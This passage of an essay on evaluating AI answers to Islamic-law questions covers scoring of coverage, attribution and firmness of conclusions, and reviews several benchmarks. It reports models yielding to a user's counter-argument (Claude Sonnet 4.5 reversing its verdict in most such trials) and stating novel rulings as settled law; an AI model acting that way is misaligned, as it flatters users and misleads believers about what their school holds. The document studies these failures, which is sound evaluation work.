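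A test of reporting mostly avoids the issue, because "Shafi'i jurists hold that touch breaks purity" is true under all of these theories. The theories matter only if the reply also judges which rulings are correct. A scorer should treat it as an overclaim if the reply concludes "so all of these rulings are correct", which is al-Ghazali's position, or "only one school can be right", which is his opponents' position. The reply can safely say that the Sunni schools regard one another's rulings as legitimate, since both camps accept this.

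### Coverage, attribution and weight

Jurists first write a scoring key that lists the main positions on a question, who holds each one, and how much weight it carries. For old disputes, they can draw on classical books that record jurists' disagreements. Ibn Rushd, a twelfth-century judge and philosopher, wrote one that also explains the reasons for them.

Coverage is the share of main positions that appear in the reply. It should count positions rather than schools, because two schools may hold the same one. On the touch question, for example, the four Sunni schools hold three positions. The tester also has to decide which traditions to include. FiqhQA covers only the four Sunni schools, while *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) covers seven schools, three of them Shi'i. Twelver Shi'i jurists agree with the Hanafis that ordinary touch does not break purity, so including them adds no new position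 on this question.

Attribution measures whether the reply pairs each position with the right school or court. The tester needs both the share of the reply's pairings that are right and the share of the answer key's pairings that the reply contains. With only the first figure, a model could get a perfect score by giving a single pairing it was sure of.

| Reply to the touch question | Positions covered | Pairings right |
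|---|---|---|
| "Touch breaks purity." | 1 of 3 | None given |
| "Some scholars say it does, some say it does not, and some say it depends on desire." | 3 of 3 | None given |
| "Shafi'is say it does, Hanafis say it does not, and Malikis and Hanbalis say it depends on desire." | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| The same reply with the Shafi'is and Hanafis swapped | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The swapped reply is arguably the worst of the four because it sounds well informed, and a Shafi'i who trusts it may pray in a state that Shafi'i jurists consider impure.

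Leaving out the schools' names can also mislead people who follow no particular school. Suppose a man washes for prayer, then bleeds from a cut and touches his wife. Hanafi jurists say that flowing blood breaks purity and touch does not, and Shafi'i jurists say the reverse. If a reply says that "many scholars" excuse the bleeding and "many scholars" excuse the touch, he may conclude that he can pray, yet under either school he would have to wash again. Jurists call combining rulings from different schools in this way *talfiq*, and many forbid it.

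Weight is the standing a reply gives each position, compared with the standing the key gives it. The key probably can't be more precise than rough categories such as consensus, majority, even split, minority and isolated opinion, because counting schools, scholars or followers would produce different percentages and jurists have no agreed way to choose among them. Weight is easier to judge for court decisions, because after a 2–1 decision the majority's reasoning binds lower courts and the dissent does not. A reply inflates a minority view when it puts the view in too high a category, or mentions it without saying that few scholars hold it.

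The cryptocurrency question needs a more detailed answer key, because the positions come with dates and conditions. "Malaysia allows cryptocurrency" omits the limit to registered exchanges, and "Indonesia forbids it" omits the exception for some tokens. A scorer should check the body, the year and the condition as well as the verdict. The key can't realistically cover every position, since any council may issue a new fatwa at any time. It seems reasonable to require one body that forbids cryptocurrency, one that allows it on conditions, and a statement that the debate continues. It is harder to decide how much weight an answer should give each council, since each speaks mainly for its own country, and a user in Kuala Lumpur has good reason to hear about the Malaysian one first.

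There is some evidence from secular law that models have difficulty combining authorities. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long legal research tasks. Answers passed 20.4% of the time when the question required reconciling several authorities or conflicting ones, and 29.9% of the time otherwise. Every model did worse on the reconciliation questions, and the gap remained after correcting for the number of sources and the length of the marking rubric. But this category includes questions with several authorities that don't conflict, so the result does not isolate the effect of disagreement.

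### False balance

Rewarding models for reporting disagreement could teach them to report it where there is little. Newspapers made a similar mistake when they gave climate sceptics as much space as climatologists. A model could give one preacher's eccentric fatwa the same weight as the consensus of every school. A believer with a practical problem may also want to know what to do more than they want a survey of opinion.

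This is a sound objection to scoring coverage alone. The remedy, as in the novelty test, is to include settled questions and count the disputes that the model invents. The wine question is a good test because a model can make a consensus look contested using only true facts. For example, when the user asks about grape wine, the model might bring up the early Hanafi leniency towards certain other drinks.

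Deciding which minority views belong in the key is harder. Jurists call an isolated opinion that others may disregard *shadhdh*, but they do not always agree on which opinions qualify, and some isolated opinions later gain force. In the fourteenth century Ibn Taymiyya held that a husband who pronounces three divorces at once has divorced his wife only once. The standard position of all four schools was that the divorce is final, but Egypt adopted the single-divorce rule in 1929. A key that recorded only how many classical jurists held each view would mislead an Egyptian couple, so it should also record which view now has legal force and where.

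When a believer wants guidance, a model can give the ruling of the user's own school first and then add that other schools differ. A tester can write each item in two versions, one with the user's school named and one without, and should give credit for the added statement in both. A Hanafi who never hears that other schools exist would be in the kind of echo chamber that Ahmad warns chatbots may create when they tailor replies to the user's preferences.

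### Which school a model picks

In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. In 800 of the jurisprudence questions, all four options are correct, and each is the ruling of a different Sunni school. The model is not shown which school each option comes from, and the prompt tells it to answer with a single letter. Abdelaal and colleagues reasoned that a model with no preference would pick each school about 25% of the time.

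Gemini 3 Flash came close to an even split. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and models specialised in Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi option, at 32–33%. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference stays statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 models at once, but this does not fit their percentages. With 800 questions, a 35.6% share for one school gives a chi-squared statistic (a measure of departure from an even split) of at least 48, well above the 15 or so needed to pass their corrected threshold. They may have calculated the statistic from percentages instead of counts, which would make it eight times too small. If the reported share is right, GPT-5.1's preference is very unlikely to be chance.

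A model that picked each school equally often could still fail its users on these questions, because it would give each user one school's ruling without naming the school. A Maliki would get the Maliki ruling only about a quarter of the time. The format also prevents a model from answering that the schools differ, so the results show which school it picks when it has to choose, but not whether it would otherwise have reported the dispute.

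The 25% baseline has another problem. One published sample question is whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. In the Hanafi option the marriage is valid, and in the other three, which are worded differently, it is invalid. A model that chose at random between "valid" and "invalid" would pick the Hanafi option half the time, and so would appear to favour the Hanafis.

Two other parts of the benchmark come closer to testing coverage and attribution. In 820 questions, the model must pick a named school's ruling. The wrong options often include other schools' rulings, and models sometimes picked one of these. In another 780, the model must identify where the schools agree or differ, for instance whether their disagreement over shortening a traveller's prayers concerns its timing or its legal classification. The best models scored lowest on these comparative questions,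 with a top score of 76.7%. The answers all come from one encyclopedia of the four schools, which limits coverage of minority views within a school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* likewise found that models performed unevenly across the four schools and between languages.

So the better models can identify many of the positions that different schools hold. To test whether they report these differences unprompted, Abdelaal and colleagues could ask the 800 questions again without the answer options, since they already have every school's ruling to mark the replies against.

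### Open-ended answers from six systems

Akbar and colleagues collected free-form replies for *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put questions to chatbots of their choice, and the analysis compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. The team wrote 50 questions in ten sets of five but based its conclusions on five sets (25 questions) for which it considered the responses complete.

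On a scale from 1 to 5, the systems together scored about 4.4 for interpreting the Qur'an, but only 2.1 for legal reasoning and 2.3 for sensitivity to the schools. For handling uncertainty, Gemini scored 3.8 and Claude 3.7, ahead of the other four. The most common faults included crediting opinions to unnamed "scholars" and merging different views into one. These failures of attribution and coverage were much more common than fabrication.

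One of the 25 questions asks whether music is allowed and adds "Explain different opinions", so it cannot test whether a model would mention the dispute unprompted. "What breaks wudu?" is more useful, because a full answer has to address whether touching a woman breaks *wudu*, the washing before prayer. The Australian replies discussed differences between the schools, including on this point, while the British ones were shorter and mostly gave broad principles. Claude and Gemini went into more detail about the schools, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek tended to simplify. Participants chose their own tools, so the effect of location cannot be separated from the effect of the system used. Akbar and colleagues suggest that the Australians may also have asked for more detail.

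The scores are weak evidence for ranking the systems. The paper does not report model versions or how far the raters agreed. Its example of an overconfident ruling, on insurance, comes from a set outside the 25 analysed questions. More fundamentally, the score for handling uncertainty combines recognising ambiguity, acknowledging scholarly disagreement and avoiding overconfidence. A model that hedged on everything might score well without being able to state what any school holds, which is the confusion Ahmad warns about.

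### Verdicts that change from run to run

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment gives good reasons to doubt that a model's inconsistency is a sign of unsettled law. A model that decides for the tenant in some runs and for the landlord in others may not have picked up on a real dispute.

OpenAI's o1 model condensed each of the 500 split decisions into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each answered who should win, 20 times per question, with the temperature at zero, which should minimise randomness. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Gemini was unstable on 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Claude on 10.6%. o1 itself, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was tested on 50 of the questions and was unstable on 14.

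The judges had split on every one of these cases, yet Claude gave the same verdict all 20 times on 89.4% of them, so a consistent verdict does not mean that the law is settled. Varying verdicts also don't prove that the law is unsettled, partly because the dataset has no settled questions, on which the models' verdicts might vary just as much.

If instability reflected the state of the law, different models should be unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected by chance, but the correlations between pairs of models were only 0.12 to 0.18. A small part of the instability may be shared, but that could come from the way o1 summarised the cases.

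Instability can have causes unrelated to law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest small differences in how servers round and add numbers as a cause. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews work that also attributes instability to random sampling and the framing of prompts, and notes growing evidence that more capable models are not necessarily more stable. These causes are not visible in the replies. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only different weightings of the same arguments, so the replies can read like the majority and dissent in a split court.

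The counts also do not measure how divided the experts are. If a model favours one party in 14 of 20 runs, that is no evidence that 70% of judges would. Whether a model is labelled "unstable" depends partly on how often the tester asks. If a model gives its less common verdict in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing that verdict at least once is about 10% in 5 runs and 33% in 20.

As of October 2026, a search has found no rerun of the 500 questions on models released this year. The closest experiment is Suttle and Lillis's in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which used 15 cases, five from the American dataset and the rest from recent split decisions in England and Wales and in Ireland. A dissent is good evidence that experts disagree, but a unanimous judgment is weaker evidence that they agree, because judges may keep their doubts to themselves.

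Suttle and Lillis tested 20 model configurations. Given only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict in 95–97% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 89–93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89–92%. The lowest figure was 71%, for Magistral Small. These are shares of runs, so they can't be compared directly with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures, which are shares of questions. Suttle and Lillis then gave the models arguments for both sides and swapped the order of the parties, which has no legal significance. The swap reversed the verdict in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14–17% for GPT-5.1, 16–18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for GPT-5 nano at its lowest reasoning setting. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also reports unstable interpretations from a range of newer models tested on what words ordinarily mean in legal disputes.

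Pressure from a user can affect some models' verdicts on disputed questions even more than order does. Suttle and Lillis let a model give its verdict and then argued for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55–66% of trials, but it reached the opposite verdict in only 11–18% when it saw the same argument without its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts in 6–11% of trials under the same pressure.

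Both experiments forced the model to name a winner. A test of whether it reports disagreement could use the same manipulations and check whether the model still lists the different positions. For example, a user might add to the touch question, "Surely touching my wife can't break my wudu?" The Hanafi ruling would support him, but the reply should still tell him that Shafi'i jurists disagree.

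## Judging analogical arguments and the strength of their conclusions

When jurists disagree, a model can report each side's position. On the two-copies question it has none to report, so a reply that goes further than "I know of no ruling" has to argue from cases that jurists have already decided. A tester can judge how good that argument is and whether the model states its conclusion more firmly than the argument allows, but can't mark the conclusion itself right or wrong.

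### The four parts of an analogy

Textbooks of Islamic legal theory usually explain analogical reasoning by extending the ban on grape wine to other intoxicants, such as whisky:

- The decided case is grape wine, which the Qur'an tells believers to shun.
- The new case is whisky, which the Qur'an does not mention.
- The operative cause is that grape wine intoxicates, as whisky does.
- The ruling, that drinking it is forbidden, carries over from wine to whisky.

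Most of a jurist's work in drawing an analogy is finding the operative cause of the original ruling. Grape wine is intoxicating, but it is also liquid, fermented and made from fruit, and the jurist has to show that none of these other features explains the ban on it. One classical method is to look at when the ruling changes. Fresh grape juice is lawful, wine is not, and wine that has turned to vinegar by itself is lawful again. The liquid comes from grapes at all three stages, but it can intoxicate only at the stage when it is forbidden.

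The example is slightly artificial, because jurists often hold that a well-known hadith covers whisky directly, without analogy. In it, the Prophet says that every intoxicant is wine and that all wine is forbidden. A model that calls whisky forbidden "by analogy with wine" is following the textbooks, but it makes the ruling sound less well supported than most jurists consider it.

### How an analogy fails

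A jurist may pick the wrong cause for a rule. Hadith forbid people to exchange any of six goods (gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt) for a larger amount of the same good. The four Sunni schools all extend this to rice, but for different reasons. Hanafi jurists say the cause is that people sell these goods by weight or volume. Shafi'i jurists say the cause is that gold and silver are money and the other four are food. So Hanafi jurists forbid swapping one kilo of iron for two, and Shafi'i jurists allow it. A model can give the right answer on rice using the wrong cause for the user's school, and the error will not show until the user asks about iron.

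The new case may also lack the cause of the original ruling. Many medieval jurists extended the ban on wine to hashish. Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist, agreed that hashish harms the mind but denied that it intoxicates as wine does, so he did not apply the penalty for drinking wine to people who ate hashish.

Even when the cause is present, a relevant difference can defeat the analogy. A general anaesthetic removes awareness more completely than alcohol does, yet jurists allow it because the patient has a medical need.

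Finally, another decided case may be a closer match than the one the argument uses. Classical Islamic jurists asked what a killer owed for a slave whose market price was higher than the fixed compensation for a free person. They could treat the slave as property, so that the killer owed the full price, or as a person, so that he owed no more than for a free one. Most schools chose the full price, while Abu Hanifa capped it. A missed case like this will be the hardest failure for an evaluator to spot, because the reply may not mention it.

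The schools also disagree about when a jurist may use analogy. According to Omran and colleagues, Hanafi jurists sometimes prefer an analogy to a hadith that has a single line of transmission and no corroboration, Shafi'i jurists require a clear operative cause drawn from valid texts, and Hanbali jurists use analogy only when they have no textual guidance. The Zahiris, a small Sunni school, reject analogy altogether. An evaluator therefore has to know which school's standards the reply is meant to follow.

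### Analogy in the common law

Common-law judges also argue from decided cases and can go wrong in the same ways. In *Adams v New Jersey Steamboat Company* (1896), a thief took money from a passenger's locked cabin on a night steamboat. Innkeepers had to compensate guests for such thefts even if the innkeepers had not been careless, but railways had to compensate passengers in open sleeping cars only if the railways had been careless. New York's highest court decided that the cabin was more like a room at an inn, so the passenger won.

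*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests models on legal reasoning of this kind, gives an exact definition of a relevant difference. It treats each case as a list of factors, each favouring the plaintiff or the defendant. A factor that the two cases don't share makes the earlier one a poor analogy in two situations:

1. It favoured the winner of the earlier case and is absent from the new one.
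2. It favours the loser of the earlier case and is present only in the new one.

In the worked example, the defendant won the earlier case. In both cases the plaintiff had taken no security measures, which favours the defendant, so that factor does not distinguish them. But the defendant knew the information was confidential only in the new case. This favours the plaintiff, so a lawyer could use it to argue that the court should not follow the earlier decision.

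The method works only if lawyers agree on which side each factor favours. They may agree on confidential information, but they have never had to decide whether using two copies of one program as the AI agents in a sale counts for or against the sale.

A court also changes the law when it rules by analogy, so after *Adams* a lawyer in New York could state the ruling without hedging. An analogy drawn by a jurist or a model doesn't change the law. Most classical theorists also wanted the decided case to rest on a text or on consensus, because any doubt about one analogy carries over to another built on it. Later jurists did extend their own school's rulings to new cases. An argument about the two copies would have to do the same, because jurists developed the rule about one agent acting for both sides.

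### Why one grade is not enough

An evaluator could score the inference out of five, with one point each for describing a real decided case correctly, identifying its operative cause with a reason, showing that the new case has that cause, addressing the most obvious difference between the two cases, and raising the closest rival case. This score would measure only the argument, not how firmly the model states the conclusion.

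The second grade compares the conclusion's stated strength with its support. Before seeing any replies, jurists decide the firmest statement that the question allows. The evaluator then marks each reply as overstated, fitting or understated. (Placing wording on a scale of firmness is a measurement problem of its own.)

The grade for an argument can differ widely from the grade for how strongly its conclusion is stated. "Grape wine is forbidden because it is red" is a terrible argument, but its conclusion is not overstated, because the Qur'an, hadith and consensus independently support it. A model can also argue carefully for a new ruling and then present it as established law. That reply may be more harmful than a poorly argued one, because a reader who finds the reasoning sound has more reason to believe that the ruling is established. Averaging the grades would let the good argument offset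 the overstated conclusion.

A good argument deserves a firmer conclusion than a bad one, up to a point. A jurist who has dealt with the obvious objections may say "probably" where a careless one should say "possibly". But one jurist, however careful, can't show by reasoning alone that other jurists would accept the argument, so even an excellent new analogy doesn't justify saying "Islamic law holds".

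### The two-copies question under both grades

The obvious analogy is with one human agent who acts for both buyer and seller. Some Hanbalis allow such a sale, but many jurists reject it and have given several reasons. Whether the analogy holds depends on which of those reasons is the operative cause.

When one agent acts for both buyer and seller, Shafi'i jurists stress his divided loyalty, since he should seek a high price for the seller and a low one for the buyer. Two copies of a model have separate instructions, so each might bargain properly. But they might also share a habit of settling quickly at a round number, and a jurist would need evidence from engineers to find out. Hanafi jurists stress that an agent personally takes on duties under the sale, so a single agent would owe the price and the goods to himself. Programs don't owe anything, so on this view the cause is absent and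 the analogy fails. Another possible objection to a single agent is that a sale needs two parties, one to offer and one to accept. To apply this to two copies, a jurist must first decide whether they are one party or two, which is the original question.

The rival analogy compares the two copies to human agents who learned their trade from the same master and follow the same handbook. Each represents one side, and if both stay within their authority, the sale binds their principals even if neither principal has seen the terms. If such a sale is binding because each side has its own representative, two separately instructed copies may meet that condition. Both analogies assume that a program can be an agent. If it is only a tool, a jurist would have to ask instead whether the owners consented to terms they never saw.

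With two analogies pointing in opposite directions and no authority to choose between them, a fitting conclusion has to be tentative. Here is how four possible replies might score:

| Reply | Inference | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "In Islamic law this sale is void, because one agent may not represent both parties." | 1 of 5 | Overstated |
| "One agent may not act for both sides, because his loyalty is divided. Two copies run separately, as two agents with one teacher do, but they share every habit of judgment, so the danger remains. Islamic law voids the sale." | 5 of 5 | Overstated |
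| "I know of no ruling. The sale may be void, because one company made both copies." | 0 of 5 | Fits |
| "I know of no ruling. If the ban on one agent for both sides rests on divided loyalty, and copies share their biases, the sale may be void. If they count as two agents, it may bind." | 4 of 5 | Fits |

The last reply loses a point because it leaves out the fact that the copies run separately and have different instructions. It would still serve many users better than the second reply, even though the second reply has the better argument.

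### Supplying the rival analogy

A tester can check whether a model takes rival analogies into account by supplying one. In one version of the prompt, the two-copies question comes with a short, accurate summary of the rule against one agent acting for both sides. The other version adds a similarly short summary of the rule on two agents with the same training. The model answers each version several times, each time in a new conversation. An evaluator who doesn't know which version produced a reply then records which answer the reply favours and how firmly.

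If the model is weighing the analogies, its conclusion should be more tentative when it has seen both than when it has seen only one. A model that moves from "Islamic law voids this sale" to "Islamic law upholds this sale" fails, because its conclusion is as firm as before and it has only followed the newest argument. If the first reply was already tentative and raised the rival analogy unprompted, the conclusion has little room to weaken, so the tester should count this as a pass.

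The new conversation matters because some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, give way when a user argues against their earlier answer. A tester who supplied the rival in a follow-up message could mistake giving way for good legal judgment.

Weakening can have other causes, so the test needs controls. One control adds a decided case of the same length that has no bearing on the sale. Suppose a model's conclusion weakens on 24 of 40 novel questions (60%) with the rival analogy and on 18 (45%) with the irrelevant case. Then only 15 percentage points of the effect come from the rival's content, and the rest is a reaction to any extra text. Another control supplies a rival that plainly fails, and a third uses a settled question. A model told that vinegar is lawful, although it also comes from grapes, should still conclude just as firmly that grape wine is forbidden.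 The tester should also swap the order of the two analogies.

The test can also remove a difference between the cases. In the confidential-information example from *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, removing the fact that the defendant knew the information was confidential leaves no difference between them. A model that weighs differences should then follow the earlier decision more firmly.

Users will rarely supply the rival analogy, so the tester should also record how often the model raises it when the prompt contains only the first analogy. A model might weigh rival analogies well when given them but never look for them on its own.

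### IslamicLegalBench

Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues built *IslamicLegalBench* to measure how well models know and reason about Islamic law. An expert in Islamic law drew its 718 items from 38 legal texts. The items are divided into 13 tasks, which fall into three tiers by how demanding they would be for a human scholar. The low tier covers facts about books and authors, the moderate tier exact conditions and distinctions, and the high tier legal reasoning. In the largest task, with 267 items, the model only has to identify whether a named book discusses a given topic. Two tasks concern operative causes and analogies. The first has 63 items and the second, which involves applying a principle to new facts, has 12, so together they make up about a tenth of the benchmark.

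Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models in English without access to any sources, and OpenAI's o3 graded the replies. The table gives their results for prompts that included worked examples. Without the examples, no model's overall score changed by more than about 4 points. Each tier score is the plain average of the task scores in that tier.

| Model | Low tier | Moderate tier | High tier | Operative cause (63 items) | New facts (12 items) | False premises accepted (of 51) | Abstained |
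|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% | 65% | 78% | 6 right | 9 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 46% | 67% | 75% | 7 right | 4 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 45% | 61% | 71% | 6 right | 4 | 0.5% |
| Grok-4 | 71% | 41% | 64% | 75% | 6 right | 13 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 35% | 63% | 76% | 7 right | 31 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 53% | 28% | 58% | 67% | 6 right | 24 | 0.0% |
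| Llama 4 Maverick | 60% | 26% | 43% | 54% | 7 right | 21 | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 3 right | 44 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 14% | 39% | 35% | 6 right | 37 | 0.8% |

Overall scores ranged from 67.65% for GPT-5 to 30.96% for Llama 3.1 8B. The overall score is an unweighted average of the 13 tasks, so one answer in the smallest task, which has five items, changes it by about 1.5 points. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 2 points. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

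Every model did worst on the moderate tier. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that a model can discuss broad legal principles fluently without knowing the exact wording of the texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, correctly explained why a Hanafi manual forbids selling one debt for another. But when asked for the manual's conditions for a forward sale, it invented two. Marking may also play a part, since graders have less room to be generous with a list of six conditions than with an explanation of a principle.

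The 12 items on new facts are too few to rank the models. Llama 3.1 8B, by far the smallest model, got as many right as GPT-5, and Claude's 7 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate between about 32% and 81%.

The published example of these items also shows how hard it is to write one that requires analogy. In the example, someone sells a specific car he plans to buy from a dealer next week, and the model must apply the ban on selling what one does not own. In a hadith, a merchant asks the Prophet about selling customers goods he would then buy in the market, and the Prophet tells him not to sell what he does not have. The facts are almost the same, so an existing rule plainly covers the car.

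The operative-cause items have a related weakness. Elmahjub and colleagues define the operative cause as the "effective cause or wisdom" behind a ruling, but classical theorists usually kept a ruling's cause apart from its purpose. For example, a traveller may shorten his prayers, and the purpose is usually said to be to spare him hardship. But the cause is travel, so a porter who exhausts himself at work in his home town may not shorten his. A model that confused cause with purpose could explain the traveller's ruling well and then wrongly extend it to the porter.

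Five of the nine models (six in the abstract) accepted more than 40% of the false premises. In 45 of the 51 items, the false premise is about the school, author or date of a book, such as a question that describes a famous Hanafi work as Maliki. The other 6 misstate the law, for example by requiring four male witnesses to a marriage instead of two. The results therefore measure knowledge of books more than whether a model would reject a bad analogy.

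The nine models rarely abstained. Claude abstained most, mainly when asked which other jurists an author cites. On the 12 items about new facts, the models abstained in 5 of 108 replies. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident, but they did not measure how firmly the replies were worded, so a wrong answer full of caveats counts the same as one without any.

### What a single reference answer misses

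Suppose someone added the two-copies question to the benchmark with this reference answer: "By analogy with one agent acting for both sides, the sale is void." The published grading rules would treat three possible replies as follows.

The first answer states that Islamic law voids the sale under the rule about one agent for two parties. It gets full marks because it contains every core element of the reference. The second gives the same analogy and conclusion but adds that no jurist is known to have ruled on the point. It also gets full marks, unless the judge decides that the caution changes the meaning. The third cautiously argues from the same rule that the sale may be binding. It gets zero because it contradicts the reference, and the rules automatically label every incorrect answer a hallucination.

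So the overstated reply scores at least as well as the careful one. Nor would it be labelled a hallucination, because under the rules an answer marked correct never receives that label. A model could invent a consensus of jurists to support the right conclusion and lose no marks if the judge treated the invention as a side detail. For the high tier, Elmahjub and colleagues graded only final answers, because the dataset has no reference reasoning to compare with the model's.

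In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) narrowed each question, often by naming a source, an author or a school, because scores become unstable when recognised scholars give several valid answers to a broad question. For 32 of their 772 open-ended questions without a source passage, they list several acceptable answers. This is sensible for testing knowledge of classical books, but a question nobody has ruled on lacks the kind of fixed answer that "What does al-Nawawi's manual say?" has. Longer lists wouldn't prevent overstatement, because a model could present any of the listed answers as established law.

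The remedy is to add a second field to each reference, giving the firmest statement the evidence allows. Jurists could add this field to the existing 75 items on causes and new facts, and evaluators could then regrade the stored replies without running the models again. Most of those items would probably allow an unqualified answer because they concern rulings in known texts, so detecting overstated analogies would require new items.

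### Comparing models with the ranks of jurist

Omran and colleagues are more sceptical about whether models can judge evidence at all. Their study is a qualitative comparison with no new experiment. They describe how language models work, set out the abilities that classical writers expected of each rank of jurist, and use published evaluations to judge how far models meet these expectations.

They find that models can summarise and classify legal texts, and so partly simulate the theorist, who analyses the body of rulings. Models are inadequate as muftis, who must understand the questioner's intentions, local customs and the likely consequences of a fatwa. Models also fall short of the jurists who compare a school's conflicting opinions and pick the strongest, because models can list the opinions but do not rank them. They recall more than the ordinary follower but cannot verify what they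 recall.

Omran and colleagues describe a ranking of jurists by the modern Syrian scholar Wahba al-Zuhayli that is useful for grading analogies. Al-Zuhayli separates the jurist who extends a school's logic to unaddressed questions from the jurist of fatwa, who applies existing rulings without developing new analogies. A model that answers the two-copies question by analogy is attempting to extend the logic, even if the user only expected it to apply existing rulings.

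Omran and colleagues' most relevant claim here is that models cannot judge the strength of evidence or tell certain proofs from probable ones. They add that models do not make this distinction unless the text spells it out, and that models treat all memorised texts as equally plausible unless explicitly prompted otherwise. The claim is therefore about what models do by default, and anyone can test it. A tester could ask a model to grade the verse behind the touch question as certain or probable in meaning, ask for the ruling in a separate conversation, and check whether the wording of the ruling matches the grade. The evaluations described in the study measure other things, such as inheritance calculations and answers from retrieved fatwas.

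Some of its evidence is also weaker than it looks. Omran and colleagues cite *IslamicLegalBench* as evidence that models are poor at identifying the operative cause, but five of the nine models scored above 70% on that task, well above what any of them scored on listing conditions. Models did score low on applying principles to new facts, but the benchmark has only 12 items for that task.

Their point about context is harder to dismiss. They quote al-Qarafi's advice that a mufti should ask a stranger about the customs of the stranger's own region before answering. Whether the owners of the two copies consented to terms they hadn't seen may likewise depend on what traders in their market expect from automated sales. A model that doesn't ask about those expectations has less support for its conclusion, however well it handles the texts.

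### Firm rulings from probable evidence

Someone trained in Islamic law might object to grading how firmly a model states its conclusions, because jurists state most rulings flatly even though they rest them on probable evidence. If a jurist may say "this sale is void" on the basis of an analogy, it seems unfair to mark a model down for the same words.

The objection is right about long-established rulings. A model can reasonably tell a follower of any of the four Sunni schools, without hedging, not to exchange rice for a larger amount of rice, even though that ban rests on analogy.

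The objection fails for new analogies because a ruling can bind in practice and still be only probable. An English judge in a civil case finds for whichever side is more likely to be right, and the loser must then pay in full, though the order to pay doesn't make the facts certain. Jurists make the same distinction, often quoting a saying attributed to al-Shafi'i that his own view is correct but may be wrong, and his opponent's is wrong but may be correct. He could hold this and still expect his followers to act on his view.

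A jurist also has authority that a model lacks. A layperson who trusts a qualified jurist may follow his conclusion, so when the jurist states it firmly, he is telling the layperson what to do. Nobody has given a model this authority, so the same words from a model can only be a report of what the law is, and on a novel question that report is false.

A model can still give firm practical advice. If the owners of the two copies want the sale to go ahead, they can read the terms and agree to them directly. That would be an ordinary sale between two people, so it would not matter which analogy was right.

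## Measuring how settled an answer sounds

To grade overstatement, a tester needs a way to measure how firm an answer's wording is.

### Wording, confidence and disclaimers

Stated strength is how settled an answer sounds. It depends only on the text and the reader, so a tester can score it without knowing which model wrote the answer.

A model's internal probability, which is separate from how settled its answer sounds, is how likely the model is to give that answer instead of another. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words or from how often it repeats an answer over many runs. A model might answer "void" in all 20 runs because the rule against one agent for both parties appears often in its training data. Its internal probability would then be close to 1, even though no jurist is known to have ruled on the question. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly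 Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) makes a related distinction between the uncertainty in a model and the certainty people express in writing.

A hedge weakens the claim itself, while a general disclaimer, such as "I am an AI, so please consult a scholar", is advice about what to do next. If a model adds the disclaimer to every religious answer, the reader can't use it to tell the wine question from the two-copies question.

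### A five-step scale

Testers can use the same scale to grade how well an answer is supported and how strongly it is stated, then subtract one grade from the other. The scale below is illustrative.

| Step | Support | Stated strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing favours any view | Offers no view |
| 1 | One untested analogy, or several that conflict | "It may be void" |
| 2 | Recognised authorities hold the view, and others of similar standing reject it | "There is a good case that it is void, but scholars disagree" |
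| 3 | Most recognised authorities hold the view | "It is very probably void" |
| 4 | Explicit text, consensus, or a long-established ruling of every school the answer speaks for | "It is void" |

Overstatement is strength minus support when strength is higher, and understatement is support minus strength when support is higher. On the two-copies question, support for either conclusion is 1, because two untested analogies lead to opposite conclusions.

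| Question | Answer | Strength | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | "In Islamic law this sale is void, because one agent may not represent both parties." | 4 | 1 | Overstated by 3 |
| Two copies | The same answer, followed by "Please consult a scholar." | 4 | 1 | Overstated by 3 |
| Two copies | "I know of no ruling. By analogy with one agent acting for both sides, the sale may be void, but the copies have separate instructions and might count as two agents." | 1 | 1 | Fits |
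| Wine | "Grape wine is forbidden." | 4 | 4 | Fits |
| Wine | "There is a good case against grape wine, but scholars disagree." | 2 | 4 | Understated by 2 |

The score for the second answer is debatable, since some readers may take its advice to consult a scholar as a sign of doubt. But a doctor who says "your wrist is broken, go and see a surgeon" isn't doubting the fracture. Even if readers scored the answer a 3, it would be overstated by 2.

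The grades apply to a claim as it is worded. "Touch breaks purity" has a support of 2, so a model that states it flatly overstates it by 2. The model can flatly state "Shafi'i jurists hold that touch breaks purity" without overstating it, because that claim has a support of 4. On disputed questions, a model can therefore often correct an overstatement by naming the school, without adding a hedge.

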